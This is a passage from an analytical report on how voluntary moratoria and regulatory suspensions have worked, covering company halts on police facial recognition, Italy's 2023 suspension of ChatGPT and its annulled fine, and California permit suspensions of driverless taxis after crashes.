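Congress has still not acted. On 25 September 2026, five of its members reintroduced a bill that would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make federal grants to states conditional on matching bans, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). Federal agencies could use such systems only if Congress explicitly authorised it, according to *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026). The bill's sponsors want to stop most police use of the technology, whereas Amazon and Microsoft had asked for a law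 to regulate it.

If Congress did nothing, Amazon's halt would lapse after a year, so the company had to decide again to keep it. Microsoft's halt continued by default because it was tied to an event, action by Congress, rather than a date. Tying a halt to an event is therefore the stronger commitment, provided the company can neither cause the event nor redefine it. The drawback is that no improvement in Microsoft's software can end its halt, even eliminating the gap in accuracy between Black women and white men. Under the European Commission's guidance, authorities are expected to review their measures as evidence arrives, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft promised to do this for its halt.

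The halts also put little pressure on anyone to pass a law. Police could buy from other suppliers, those suppliers had fewer large competitors, and Microsoft was losing no revenue from existing police customers. Microsoft did lobby for legislation, but Vanian reported that the ACLU objected to a California bill Microsoft supported, saying it would expand police use of facial recognition. A company that withholds sales until a law passes while lobbying over the law's contents is partly negotiating the terms on which it will start selling.

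### IBM's contract with the Home Office

IBM returned to facial recognition in 2023 with a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics system for the UK Home Office. The work starts with fingerprints, then adds face matching for immigration and finally for law enforcement, according to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The system will compare a person's photograph with many others in a database. In September 2020, IBM described this "one-to-many" matching as the kind of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

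An IBM spokesman denied any conflict with the 2020 letter. He said IBM still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition, and that the Home Office system could not take in video, which it would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no one-to-many system is compatible with human rights law.

IBM has the better case on the wording of the letter. It had promised to withdraw a general-purpose product, and a system built for one ministry is arguably something else. But this defence works only because Krishna did not define "general purpose". Three months after the letter, IBM had also warned about the line of business that the contract puts it in.

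The letter seems to have disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, according to TechSpot. IBM's position in 2026 therefore has to be inferred from that letter, the spokesman's restatement in 2023 and the Home Office contract. The contract is due to run until 27 June 2028, according to a Home Office notice (2023).

### Amazon's narrower moratorium

In 2020 Amazon announced a moratorium on "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". The version in the May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, is narrower. It covers only police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing persons. It has no end date or condition for lifting it, so it now works like a ban that Amazon can repeal at any time.

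The same terms contain rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. For example, a trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. These rules would have no current purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency. Amazon may be keeping them for when it resumes sales, or it may think that some agencies, perhaps federal or foreign ones, are not "police departments".

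This ambiguity became important in January 2024, when FedScoop reported that the US Justice Department had disclosed an early-stage FBI project to customise Rekognition to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images. Neither the department nor Amazon would say whether the FBI had access to face recognition. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium and pointed out that Rekognition has many functions unrelated to faces. That is a fair answer to the charge that the disclosure proved a breach, but it leaves open whether the moratorium applies to the FBI at all.

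Amazon has also denied former employee Charles Forrest's claim, made in a UK lawsuit, that it had sold Rekognition to British law enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

A more serious doubt is whether Amazon can enforce the moratorium. In November 2026, the Guardian reported from leaked documents that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse images of Palestinians with facial recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. This use would fall outside the moratorium because an army is not a police department. But AWS responded that it could not see its customers' workloads, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*.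 If that is generally true, Amazon would struggle to notice a police department, or a contractor working for one, that ignored the moratorium.

### Microsoft's stricter terms

Microsoft has broadened its restriction since 2020, when Smith promised only that the company would not sell facial recognition to police departments. The September 2026 product terms prohibit any use of Microsoft's facial recognition "by or for" a police department in the United States, and the company can suspend a customer immediately for a violation. The words "or for" matter because police can ask another organisation to run a search, as the city bans showed.

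Microsoft also screens customers before giving them access to facial recognition. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, customers must apply for access and can use the technology only for approved purposes. This lets Microsoft ask how they plan to use it, although applicants can lie.

In 2024, Microsoft extended the police restriction to the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud. It also barred police anywhere in the world from using those models to identify people in real time with body or dashboard cameras. It had previously refused a California police department's request for this kind of system, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

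Microsoft's condition for ending its halt has become vaguer. Its written statement in June 2020 called for "a strong national law grounded in human rights", as quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Won't Sell Facial Recognition Tech To Police*. The wording in the 2026 version of Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its face service is "strong regulation, grounded in human rights". The clause in the product terms has no end condition. A state law might satisfy the newer wording, and Microsoft would decide whether it did.

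The company still permits some law enforcement uses that a government authority has specifically authorised, such as helping the prosecution or defence identify a suspect who is already in custody. US police departments cannot use the service, so this permission seems to be for foreign police and perhaps American federal agencies.

### Substitution by other vendors

Smith warned in 2020 that responsible companies should not "cede this market to those who are not prepared to take a stance". His warning served Microsoft's interests, but the reasoning is sound. When one supplier stops selling, police still have photographs of suspects to identify and money to spend. Vendors that depend on police contracts cannot afford to join the halt, so the companies most willing to stop tend to be those with little or no police business, whose departure makes the least difference.

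Clearview AI continued selling to police, including the suburban force that ran face searches for Austin's officers. Clearview provides its own database of scraped images, whereas Amazon's and Microsoft's customers supply the photographs to be searched. A department that switched from Rekognition to Clearview could identify people who had never had a mugshot taken, so switching might leave the public with less privacy than if Amazon had kept selling. It is unclear how many departments switched, and some would have chosen Clearview anyway because of its database.

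Smaller companies continue to enter the market. Biometrica's offer to Milwaukee's police is one example. *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Vidizmo was promoting software that would add facial recognition to data exported from Flock's cameras. A halt by a few sellers reduces use for long only if the remaining products are worse, more expensive or slow to arrive. Face matching did not meet this condition, because several companies could already supply the software. The condition also matters for voluntary pauses by frontier laboratories.

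### What the halts achieved

The clearest result is delay. Amazon promised a one-year moratorium and has kept it for more than six years, though it has narrowed the terms. No one has shown that a US police department used Rekognition's face comparison in a criminal investigation during that time, but this is weak evidence that none did, given what AWS says about how much it can see of customers' workloads. The halt probably also made purchases more visible. A police department that already rents computing from Amazon or Microsoft cannot simply switch on face matching, and if it buys from a specialist instead, councillors and reporters can find the separate contract.

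The promises also gave the public a standard for judging the companies. Reporters could compare IBM's British contract with Krishna's letter, and Amazon answered questions about the FBI by insisting that it had kept its moratorium rather than by defending police use. Microsoft's 2024 rules extended the standard to AI models that it was not selling in June 2020.

The halts failed to push Congress into passing a federal law. They may have weakened the case for one by making the problem look partly solved, though Congress has also failed to pass many technology laws when companies had made no such promises. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future told FedScoop that companies can change their minds at any point and can decide for themselves what their promises mean. Amazon and Microsoft have not resumed sales to US police departments, so her first concern has not come true. IBM's use of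 "general purpose" and Amazon's use of "police departments" give more support to her concern about how companies interpret their promises.

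## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

A regulator, the Garante, set the terms of ChatGPT's suspension in Italy in the spring of 2023, whereas Amazon and Microsoft had set and interpreted the terms of their own halts. The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, issued nine demands twelve days later, and let the service return after OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven. The suspension lasted about four weeks. The resulting legal case lasted three years and ended, for now, with a court annulling the fine against OpenAI.

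### The leak of 20 March

On 20 March 2023, a bug in open-source software mixed up traffic between ChatGPT users, showing some of them the titles of other people's conversations in place of their own. A user reported the problem to OpenAI that morning. Those affected could also have seen other users' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The fault lasted nine hours and involved 1.2 percent of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active at the time, including 440 in Italy. These figures come from the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision fining OpenAI.

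OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. On 23 March it reported the leak to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, within the 72 hours the GDPR allows, and the next day it told the affected users. It was about to open a subsidiary in Dublin and assumed the Irish authority would pass the report on. The Garante learned of the leak from the press. In its view, OpenAI should have notified the authority of every country where users were affected, because the company had no establishment in the EU yet.

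### The urgent order

Ten days after the leak, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed order no. 112 alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for a meeting. His colleagues ratified it on 8 April. The Garante (2023) gave four grounds for the order. OpenAI had not told its users, or the other people whose data it had collected, what it did with that data. It had no appropriate legal basis for using personal data to train its models. ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes wrong, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI also did not check anyone's age, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, so younger children could receive answers unsuited to their development.

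The second ground concerns the GDPR's rule that a company may use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. The three that came up in this case were consent, a contract with the person, and the company's "legitimate interest", which has to be weighed against the person's rights. OpenAI had contracts with its users, but not with the millions of other people whose names and histories appear in text from the web.

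The Garante's press release mentioned the leak, but the order does not include it among the four grounds and refers only to media reports about how ChatGPT worked. Three days later, Antonio (2023), a contributor to a mailing list hosted by the Polytechnic University of Turin, complained that the Garante had not explained why the matter was so urgent, and guessed that the leak was the real reason. The complaint was fair, since ChatGPT had been online for four months with the same training data and no age check, and OpenAI had already fixed the bug by 30 March. The exposure of children comes closest to a reason for haste, but it had not begun that week either.

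The Garante used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a data protection authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". It had used the same power in February against Replika, a companion chatbot. The restriction on OpenAI took effect when the company received the order, and OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done in response. Under Italian law, anyone who defies such an order risks between three months and two years in prison. The GDPR also allows a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

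### What OpenAI switched off

Order 112 restricted the processing of personal data and did not mention access to ChatGPT, but OpenAI cannot run a conversation without processing the user's account details and whatever the user types. OpenAI itself therefore blocked users in Italy and told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

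Read literally, the order applied to the data of everyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT but whose details were in the training text. The suspension took ChatGPT off the Italian market but did not affect the underlying model. OpenAI went on offering models trained on that text to the rest of the world, so someone in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Milan. The Garante did not fine OpenAI for this. By 12 April, its press release *ChatGPT* (2023) described the order as a temporary limit on the processing of "Italian users' data".

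### Nine demands

OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, its managers spoke to the Garante's members by video two days later, and in letters of 6 and 7 April it asked for the restriction to be lifted. On 11 April the Garante adopted order no. 114, which contains nine demands. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven, and order 112 would lose its force once it did. According to the *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante could take further urgent action if OpenAI's measures proved inadequate, and its investigation would continue regardless.

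The table sets each demand against what OpenAI reported doing, as the Garante recorded it in the 2024 decision.

| Demand | Due in 2023 | What OpenAI delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A notice explaining to users and non-users how OpenAI uses their data for training | 30 April | A notice in its privacy policy and help centre |
| 2. A tool with which users and non-users can object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | An online form for objections and deletion requests |
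| 3. A tool for correcting false personal data, or deleting it where correction is impossible | 30 April | The same form, or an email address; OpenAI was still researching corrections |
| 4. A link to the notice that people see before they sign up, and that existing users see on their return | 30 April | Links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and a pop-up window for existing users |
| 5. Consent or legitimate interest, and not a contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Legitimate interest |
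| 6. An easy way for users to object to training on their own data, if OpenAI chose legitimate interest | 30 April | An opt-out form |
| 7. An age gate that excludes anyone who declares an age under 18 | 30 April | An age gate that excludes under-13s and asks those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| 8. A plan for real age verification, then the system itself | 31 May for the plan, 30 September for the start | A list of options on 31 May; the choice of a contractor, Yoti, on 29 September |
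| 9. An information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, agreed with the Garante | 15 May | An interview, notices in two newspapers and a web page, without the Garante's agreement |
| Retraining or deleting the model | Never demanded | Nothing |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven demands, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day (Associated Press, in The Hill's *OpenAI*, 2023). The Garante welcomed the changes and asked for the remaining two (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*).

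OpenAI had delivered less than the Garante asked for on two points. The Garante wanted the age gate to turn away everyone who gave an age under 18, at least until OpenAI could verify parental consent, but OpenAI let teenagers in if they ticked a box saying that a parent had agreed. OpenAI also had no dependable way to correct a false statement about someone. It later told the Garante that it tries to correct such errors with further training and, if that fails, stops the model from giving out any information about the person. The Garante accepted both compromises, and in 2024 it counted the age gate in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine. The conditions for lifting a suspension seem to be partly negotiable, even when a regulator sets them.

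People who did not use ChatGPT gained the most. Users had been able to opt out of training since the launch by contacting OpenAI's support staff, and since February 2023 through an online form. Non-users had no such option, and OpenAI confirmed at a hearing in 2024 that it created one only after the Garante intervened. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) points out that the new information page was also addressed to non-users. The change of legal basis was smaller. OpenAI had to remove any reference to a contract and name a different basis, but the Garante postponed deciding whether legitimate interest could justify the training.

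### Why the model survived

The Garante did not order OpenAI to retrain or delete GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and none of its nine demands required any change to the data they had already been trained on. This was even though the models were the product of unlawful processing if OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data.

The right to object therefore mostly affects future uses of a person's data. OpenAI told the Garante that when someone asks it to remove their data, it stops ChatGPT from returning the data in conversations and filters it out of the training of future models. The model already trained on the data stays in service with its output filtered. This may be enough for most people, since they fear that ChatGPT will tell strangers something about them, but it does not undo the original use of their data.

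There was a practical reason not to order OpenAI to retrain its models without Italians' personal data. OpenAI said that over 99 percent of the text in the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and that it could not exclude personal information in advance because the model needs it to learn how language works. If that is right, a retraining order would have come close to a ban on making such models. The Garante's restriction was temporary and based on a few days' inquiry, which was weak support for such a drastic order.

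### The two demands left for later

OpenAI met its first seven deadlines while ChatGPT was offline in Italy. The other two came after the service had returned, and OpenAI did worse on them.

The information campaign failed. On 15 May the newspaper *La Repubblica* ran an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and the company placed notices in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. OpenAI had not cleared these with the Garante, which objected strongly three days later. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national radio and television. In June the Garante replied that the plans were below its expectations and unlikely to reach the public, and refused to let OpenAI use its logo. OpenAI later called the episode a misunderstanding and said it had no marketing department at the time, which is plausible for a company that had fewer than 400 employees at the start of that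 year. But non-users needed the campaign most, because they had no reason to visit OpenAI's website and would not otherwise learn that they could object.

Age verification went better, though slowly. OpenAI hired Yoti, a specialist company that tells OpenAI only the result of each check. After a short trial, users could prove their age with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card. Yoti estimates age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years, so some 12-year-olds will pass for 14, but the check is still a much better barrier than a tick box. The system described in the impact assessment OpenAI gave the Garante was only for users in Italy, whereas people across Europe could use the objection form.

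### The European task force

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. On 13 April, two days after order 114, the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate the national authorities and keep them from reaching contradictory conclusions. Those authorities sit on the board, which has no power of its own to suspend a chatbot.

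In its May 2024 report, the task force reasoned that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not necessarily to supply facts, and that a probabilistic system will produce some biased or invented answers. Users are still likely to believe those answers, so OpenAI must explain how ChatGPT generates text and how unreliable it can be, but a warning does not release the company from the duty of accuracy, according to the Garante's summary of the report. A developer therefore has a duty it cannot fully meet, with no standard for how accurate its model must be.

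The members called their views preliminary because the investigations were still open. The Cross-Border Data Forum found that by March 2026 only Italy's investigation had produced a final decision about ChatGPT's first months. Soon after the Italian fine, a representative of another country's authority announced that its decision was ready and would appear imminently, but it never appeared.

### The fine of €15 million

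The Garante formally charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024, adopted its decision on 2 November and published it on 20 December (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). The fine was about 1.6 percent of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of just over $1 billion.

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis identified before launch, poor information, no age checks | €9,000,000 |
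| Failure to carry out the information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to report the leak to the Garante | €320,000 |

More than a third of the fine was for OpenAI's failure over the information campaign, and only 2 percent was for the leak that led to the suspension. The Garante took the campaign failure so seriously because the campaign had been one of its conditions for letting ChatGPT return. It also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign.

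OpenAI had argued that it released ChatGPT as a free research preview, never expected it to become a consumer product, and came under the GDPR only once people in Europe had discovered it. The Garante answered that the law applies when a company offers a service, whether or not the service becomes popular. OpenAI also cited more than 170 posts, papers and articles in which it had described its work since 2016. The Garante doubted that an ordinary person would look for privacy information in research papers, least of all someone who had never heard of the company. The Garante had the better argument on both points.

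OpenAI made a stronger argument when it said that nobody had complained to it between the launch and the end of March 2023, and inferred that users had suffered no damage. This is weak evidence, because people who do not know that a company holds their data have little reason to complain to it.

The full investigation confirmed only some of the allegations in the Garante's urgent order. It found that OpenAI had failed to inform people and had no age checks, but it dropped a related charge about children's consent to the use of their data. On legal basis, it found only that OpenAI could not show it had chosen one before the launch. The earliest document OpenAI produced was a draft dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. The Garante sent Ireland's data protection authority the harder question of whether legitimate interest can justify training on personal data at all,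 along with the charge of inaccuracy.

### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision in a Rome court on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the entire decision, including the order for a new campaign. The judge, Damiana Colla, accepted OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante no longer had the authority to decide the case, and did not rule on the other nine.

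The ground concerns the one-stop-shop, the GDPR rule under which the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. A company without such an establishment deals with each national authority separately, which is why the Garante could act alone in 2023. OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before order 112, but the Irish regulator did not recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. By then the Garante's case had been formally open for three weeks, and the decision came almost nine months later.

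The Garante saw the problem and tried to divide the case. It sent Ireland the violations that were still continuing in February 2024, such as inaccurate answers, and kept those it regarded as complete before then, such as the failure to report the leak. It relied on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion about companies that move or create their main establishment during a case. The opinion explains that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing violations.

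The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this division. "Mainly" does not mean "only", and the board's general rule is that any pending case moves to the lead authority unless someone has already made a final decision. The Garante's approach would also require a court to examine the violations in detail before it could determine which authority was allowed to examine them. It could also split one case between two regulators, as happened here. Other national authorities that had opened cases about the same conduct had passed their files to Ireland.

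The GDPR allows a national authority to act in some cross-border cases, such as when it needs to take urgent provisional measures or when the lead authority declines to handle the matter. The court found that no such exception applied to a fine imposed in November 2024. This reasoning does not undermine the two orders of 2023, because OpenAI then had no recognised establishment and there was no lead authority. The court ordered each side to bear its own costs because the question was new.

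The judgment leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga made this point in June, after the full reasoning became available, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). OpenAI's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, presented the result as a landmark victory in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). The entire fine was overturned, but no court has cleared OpenAI of the violations.

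The judgment also gives a company under investigation in one country a way to escape that country's regulator by opening an office in another. If the company obtains recognition there before the first regulator reaches a decision, the case has to move to the second country's regulator. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), calls the choice of country and the speed of recognition "a strategic lever for risk management". OpenAI may not have planned this, since it was already setting up the Irish company when the leak occurred. The rule is reasonable, because without it a company could face a separate case in every member state, but it protects the public only if the lead authority takes up the cases transferred to it.

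Whether Ireland will do so is unclear. In June 2026, more than two years after the Irish regulator became the lead authority, ADVANT Nctm only presumed that it would deal with the alleged violations. The firm described the Italian case as closed "for now" and did not report an appeal. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, when the court ruled in March, the Garante could not yet assess whether to appeal because it had not seen the court's reasoning.

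### Was the suspension proportionate?

Most complaints about proportionality have concerned the fine. OpenAI called the amount unfair and the six-month campaign disproportionate, but the court did not rule on either argument. The Cross-Border Data Forum thought it odd that OpenAI should pay almost as much as Clearview AI, which the Garante had fined €20 million over its database of scraped faces. The Forum still found the underlying violations hard to dispute.

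A more basic objection to the suspension is that OpenAI could have fixed the violations while ChatGPT was running. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and all of them lost the service. The Garante already had the power it later used in order 114, to make a company comply by a deadline. It could have sent the nine demands on 30 March and suspended the service only if OpenAI failed to comply. In order 112, the Garante neither considers this less restrictive option nor weighs the harm a shutdown would do, although the European Commission's guidance on precaution would call for both. Economists have since tried to measure the harm done by the weeks without ChatGPT.

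The suspension did work fast. OpenAI asked for a meeting within four days and had a new notice, an objection form for non-users and an age gate in place within a month. The Cross-Border Data Forum, which is otherwise sceptical about European enforcement, credits these changes to a regulator that "forced the issue" and not to any fine. It exaggerates a little by including the opt-out from training, which users already had. The Garante took 18 months after ChatGPT's return to reach its decision to fine OpenAI, and the court annulled all of it, but the changes from April 2023 remained.

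OpenAI's responses to the early and late demands support the same conclusion. It largely met the first seven in 17 days, when it had to do so before it could serve Italy again. It mishandled the media campaign, which was due two weeks after service resumed. The comparison is imperfect, because a national media campaign is harder to organise than a web form. Still, the Garante gave up its best means of pressure before it had secured the campaign, and it later fined OpenAI €5.68 million over that failure.

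A compliance order with a short deadline might have achieved as much without cutting off users' access. Ireland's regulator later needed only talks to persuade Meta to pause its AI training. But Meta had not yet started the training, had a large European business to protect and was already supervised by the Irish regulator. OpenAI, in March 2023, had no EU establishment and had launched ChatGPT without settling on a legal basis. The Garante therefore had some reason to doubt that a letter would be enough, but it did not try one first, so the case for immediate suspension depends on a guess about how OpenAI would have replied.

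## Permit suspensions of driverless cars after crashes

Driverless taxis in California, unlike ChatGPT in Italy, need permission before they launch. Under this permit regime, the agency that authorises an activity can also withdraw the authorisation. If California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges a company's cars dangerous enough, it can take them off the road at once, without a court order.

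Until 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rarely suspended driverless car permits after crashes. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing, lists action against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. In November the DMV barred a third company, Alphabet's Waymo, from sending cars onto freeways without a human at the wheel.

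### How a company gets a permit

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing with nobody at the wheel, and for deployment, which lets a company charge the public for its service. The California DMV (2021) gave deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo on 30 September 2021. A robotaxi company also needs authorisation from the California Public Utilities Commission, and the DMV's new rules leave this requirement unchanged, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

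The DMV adopted those rules on 28 April 2026, in its biggest revision since it first allowed driverless cars in 2018. Under the old rules, a company did not have to work through the permits in order. Now it must start with a safety driver and test for 50,000 miles at each stage, or 500,000 miles for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

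Fifty thousand miles is too little driving to find rare faults. Cruise estimated that serious collisions like its 2023 crash happen at most once every 10 million miles. At that rate, a fault has at most about a 1 in 200 chance of showing up in 50,000 miles.

The DMV also asks for a description of the company's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its cars are safe. The description must cover five areas, including risks specific to machine learning. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies need not submit all the underlying evidence, which "may be highly technical and voluminous", and that the DMV prescribes no single standard because none exists for automated driving. Officials can consult outside experts, but they mostly review the company's own account of its product, so the review works only if the company tells the truth.

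The DMV can approve a deployment only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Under the 2018 rules, the cars only had to be safe to operate on public roads. The phrase "exacerbating injury" fits what happened in the Cruise crash. The company carries the burden of proof, as it would under the strong form of the precautionary principle, but it has to show only that the risk is reasonable.

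### Grounds for stopping a company

The DMV suspended Cruise under the 2018 rules. The California Code of Regulations' *Section 228.20* required 30 days' notice before the DMV could suspend a deployment permit for lesser failings, such as a lapse in insurance. The DMV could suspend a permit immediately on six grounds, including its own judgment that the cars were not safe. For testing permits, the notice period was 15 days, but immediate suspension was mandatory if the safety of people on the road required it.

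The 2026 rules rearranged these grounds for deployment permits and added measures short of suspension.

| | 2018 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate action over how the cars drive | Cars "not safe for the public's operation" | Deployment poses an "imminent hazard" |
| Action over risk after 30 days' notice | No general ground | "Unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury |
| Immediate action for misrepresenting safety information | Yes | Yes |
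| Action after notice for misleading information | In the permit application | In any submission to the DMV |
| Action after notice for ignoring information requests | No specific ground | Yes |
| Measures short of suspension | None | Limits on fleet size, area, road type, weather or hours; a person in the car |

The DMV's written rules now require stronger evidence of danger to stop a deployed fleet immediately than they did in 2023, because the hazard must be imminent rather than just unreasonable. A company that is open about its cars' poor driving may therefore get 30 days' warning. The imminence requirement doesn't apply to misrepresentation, so a company that lies about safety can lose its permit the same day.

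A company that receives an immediate order has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. Its cars stay off the road in the meantime. At a hearing on a suspension, the company again carries the burden of proof and has to show why the suspension should not continue. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or a department employee the director appoints. The DMV therefore reviews its own order, which is quick but gives the company little independent protection at that stage.

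### What companies have to report

Before 2026, the DMV required companies to report crashes of test cars but not of deployed ones, although companies reported those anyway and federal rules also required reports. Now every company must send the DMV crash reports in the federal format, even if the federal government drops its own requirement. Companies also report each quarter on miles driven, system failures and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot leave without human help. The Assembly's paper says the DMV had previously learned of these only from social media and the news.

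Each car must record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company has to keep the recording for three years. That minimum would not have captured the most important part of the Cruise case, when the taxi dragged the pedestrian after the collision. The DMV can ask for more, and a company that fails to respond risks its permit.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. The notice carries no fine, and according to the Assembly's paper, it was unclear what the DMV would do with one. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers and does not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may have to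 rely on the company to report it. If the officer issues the notice without stopping the car, the DMV gets a copy directly.

### Uber in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. Uber had moved test cars to Arizona in late 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company would not apply for a testing permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed Uber without asking for a permit.

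Eight days after the crash, Ducey sent Uber a letter suspending its tests in Arizona. The order had little practical effect because Uber had already halted its tests everywhere. The company closed its Arizona operation that May.

Ducey acted 20 months before the National Transportation Safety Board finished investigating the crash. The board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, to intervene.

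The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing the risks, which would have made the state's rules more like California's. Such an application might have shown that Uber relied on a single, easily distracted person for emergency braking.

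Other companies continued testing after Herzberg's death. Seven months later, in October 2018, California gave Waymo its first permit to test with nobody at the wheel, and 60 other manufacturers had permission to test with safety drivers, according to *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018).

### Pony.ai's two setbacks

In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. Its driving system had shut down less than three seconds earlier because a diagnostic check mistook a harmless rounding error for a mismatch in the car's location. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permission to test without a driver.

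The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, was easier to satisfy than California's DMV. It recognised that Pony.ai had corrected the code straight after the crash and accepted that the three affected cars did not have to come off the road permanently. The DMV let the company resume only with a safety driver, and later acted against it again over safety violations involving its test drivers. Pony.ai had its permit back by the end of 2022 but has since moved its operations out of California.

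NHTSA assessed whether the company had fixed one defect, while the DMV had to decide whether to trust it with driverless cars on public roads. A company can fix a rounding error in days, but it needs longer to show that its other safety checks work and that it supervises its drivers.

### The suspension of Cruise

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise expand its paid taxi service to all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The DMV could only suspend the company's permits, revoke them or leave them alone, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise was still licensed to run taxis when the 2 October crash happened.

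The taxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. At a meeting the next day, Cruise showed the DMV and the California Highway Patrol a video that ended before the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full footage and received it on 13 October. Eleven days later, it suspended the company's deployment and driverless testing permits.

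The DMV gave two reasons for withdrawing each permit, one about driving and one about honesty.

| Permit | Reason related to driving | Reason related to honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The cars were not safe for public operation | Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
| Driverless testing | Public safety required immediate suspension | Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging put the public at unreasonable risk |

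The car in the crash was operating under Cruise's deployment permit, but the California DMV (2023) suspended the company's driverless testing permit as well, reasoning that its test cars might behave in the same way. The suspension had no end date and would last until Cruise showed that it had corrected the deficiencies. Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

It is hard to say how much the concealment mattered by itself, because the DMV discovered it at the same time as the facts Cruise had concealed. The DMV left Cruise's permits in place while it believed that the taxi had hit the woman and stopped. It then learned that the taxi had also dragged her and that Cruise had not disclosed this. Either discovery was legally enough to suspend the deployment permit.

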